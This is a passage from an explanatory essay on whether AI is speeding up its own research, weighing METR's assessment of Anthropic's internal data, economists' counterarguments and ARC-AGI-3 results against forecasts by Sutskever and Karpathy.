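Newer evidence suggests it may be rising quickly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If that doubling took fewer than five ECI points, it would pass the 15% test. However, self-reports like these tend to be too high, and coding is only part of research.

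According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

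METR's result is consistent with the September estimate, because AI can double the pace of research while people keep adding staff and chips, even if progress would slow once they stopped. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Will scaling supply the missing abilities?

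Some people expect larger models and more training of the current kind to solve the problems of memory, generalisation and reliability without a separate invention for each. Astra scored 62.7%, compared with its predecessor's 7.8% under the same conditions. This is good evidence for their view, because the games are unfamiliar and the standard harness gave Astra no better memory. But the score alone doesn't show whether the gain came from scale or from a new idea. Sutskever thinks that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do, and that the field needs new research.

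Several cautious predictions have already failed. ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people to learn a new game, even when it won. But Astra, using OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning effort, took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, but then found that it probably had.

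Other claims have held up better. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and it still says so. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, list Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao among those who say that AI working alone makes only the easiest research advances. METR's results on designing tests are consistent with this view, although they cover only a few kinds of work. Karpathy's forecast of about a decade has almost nine years left.
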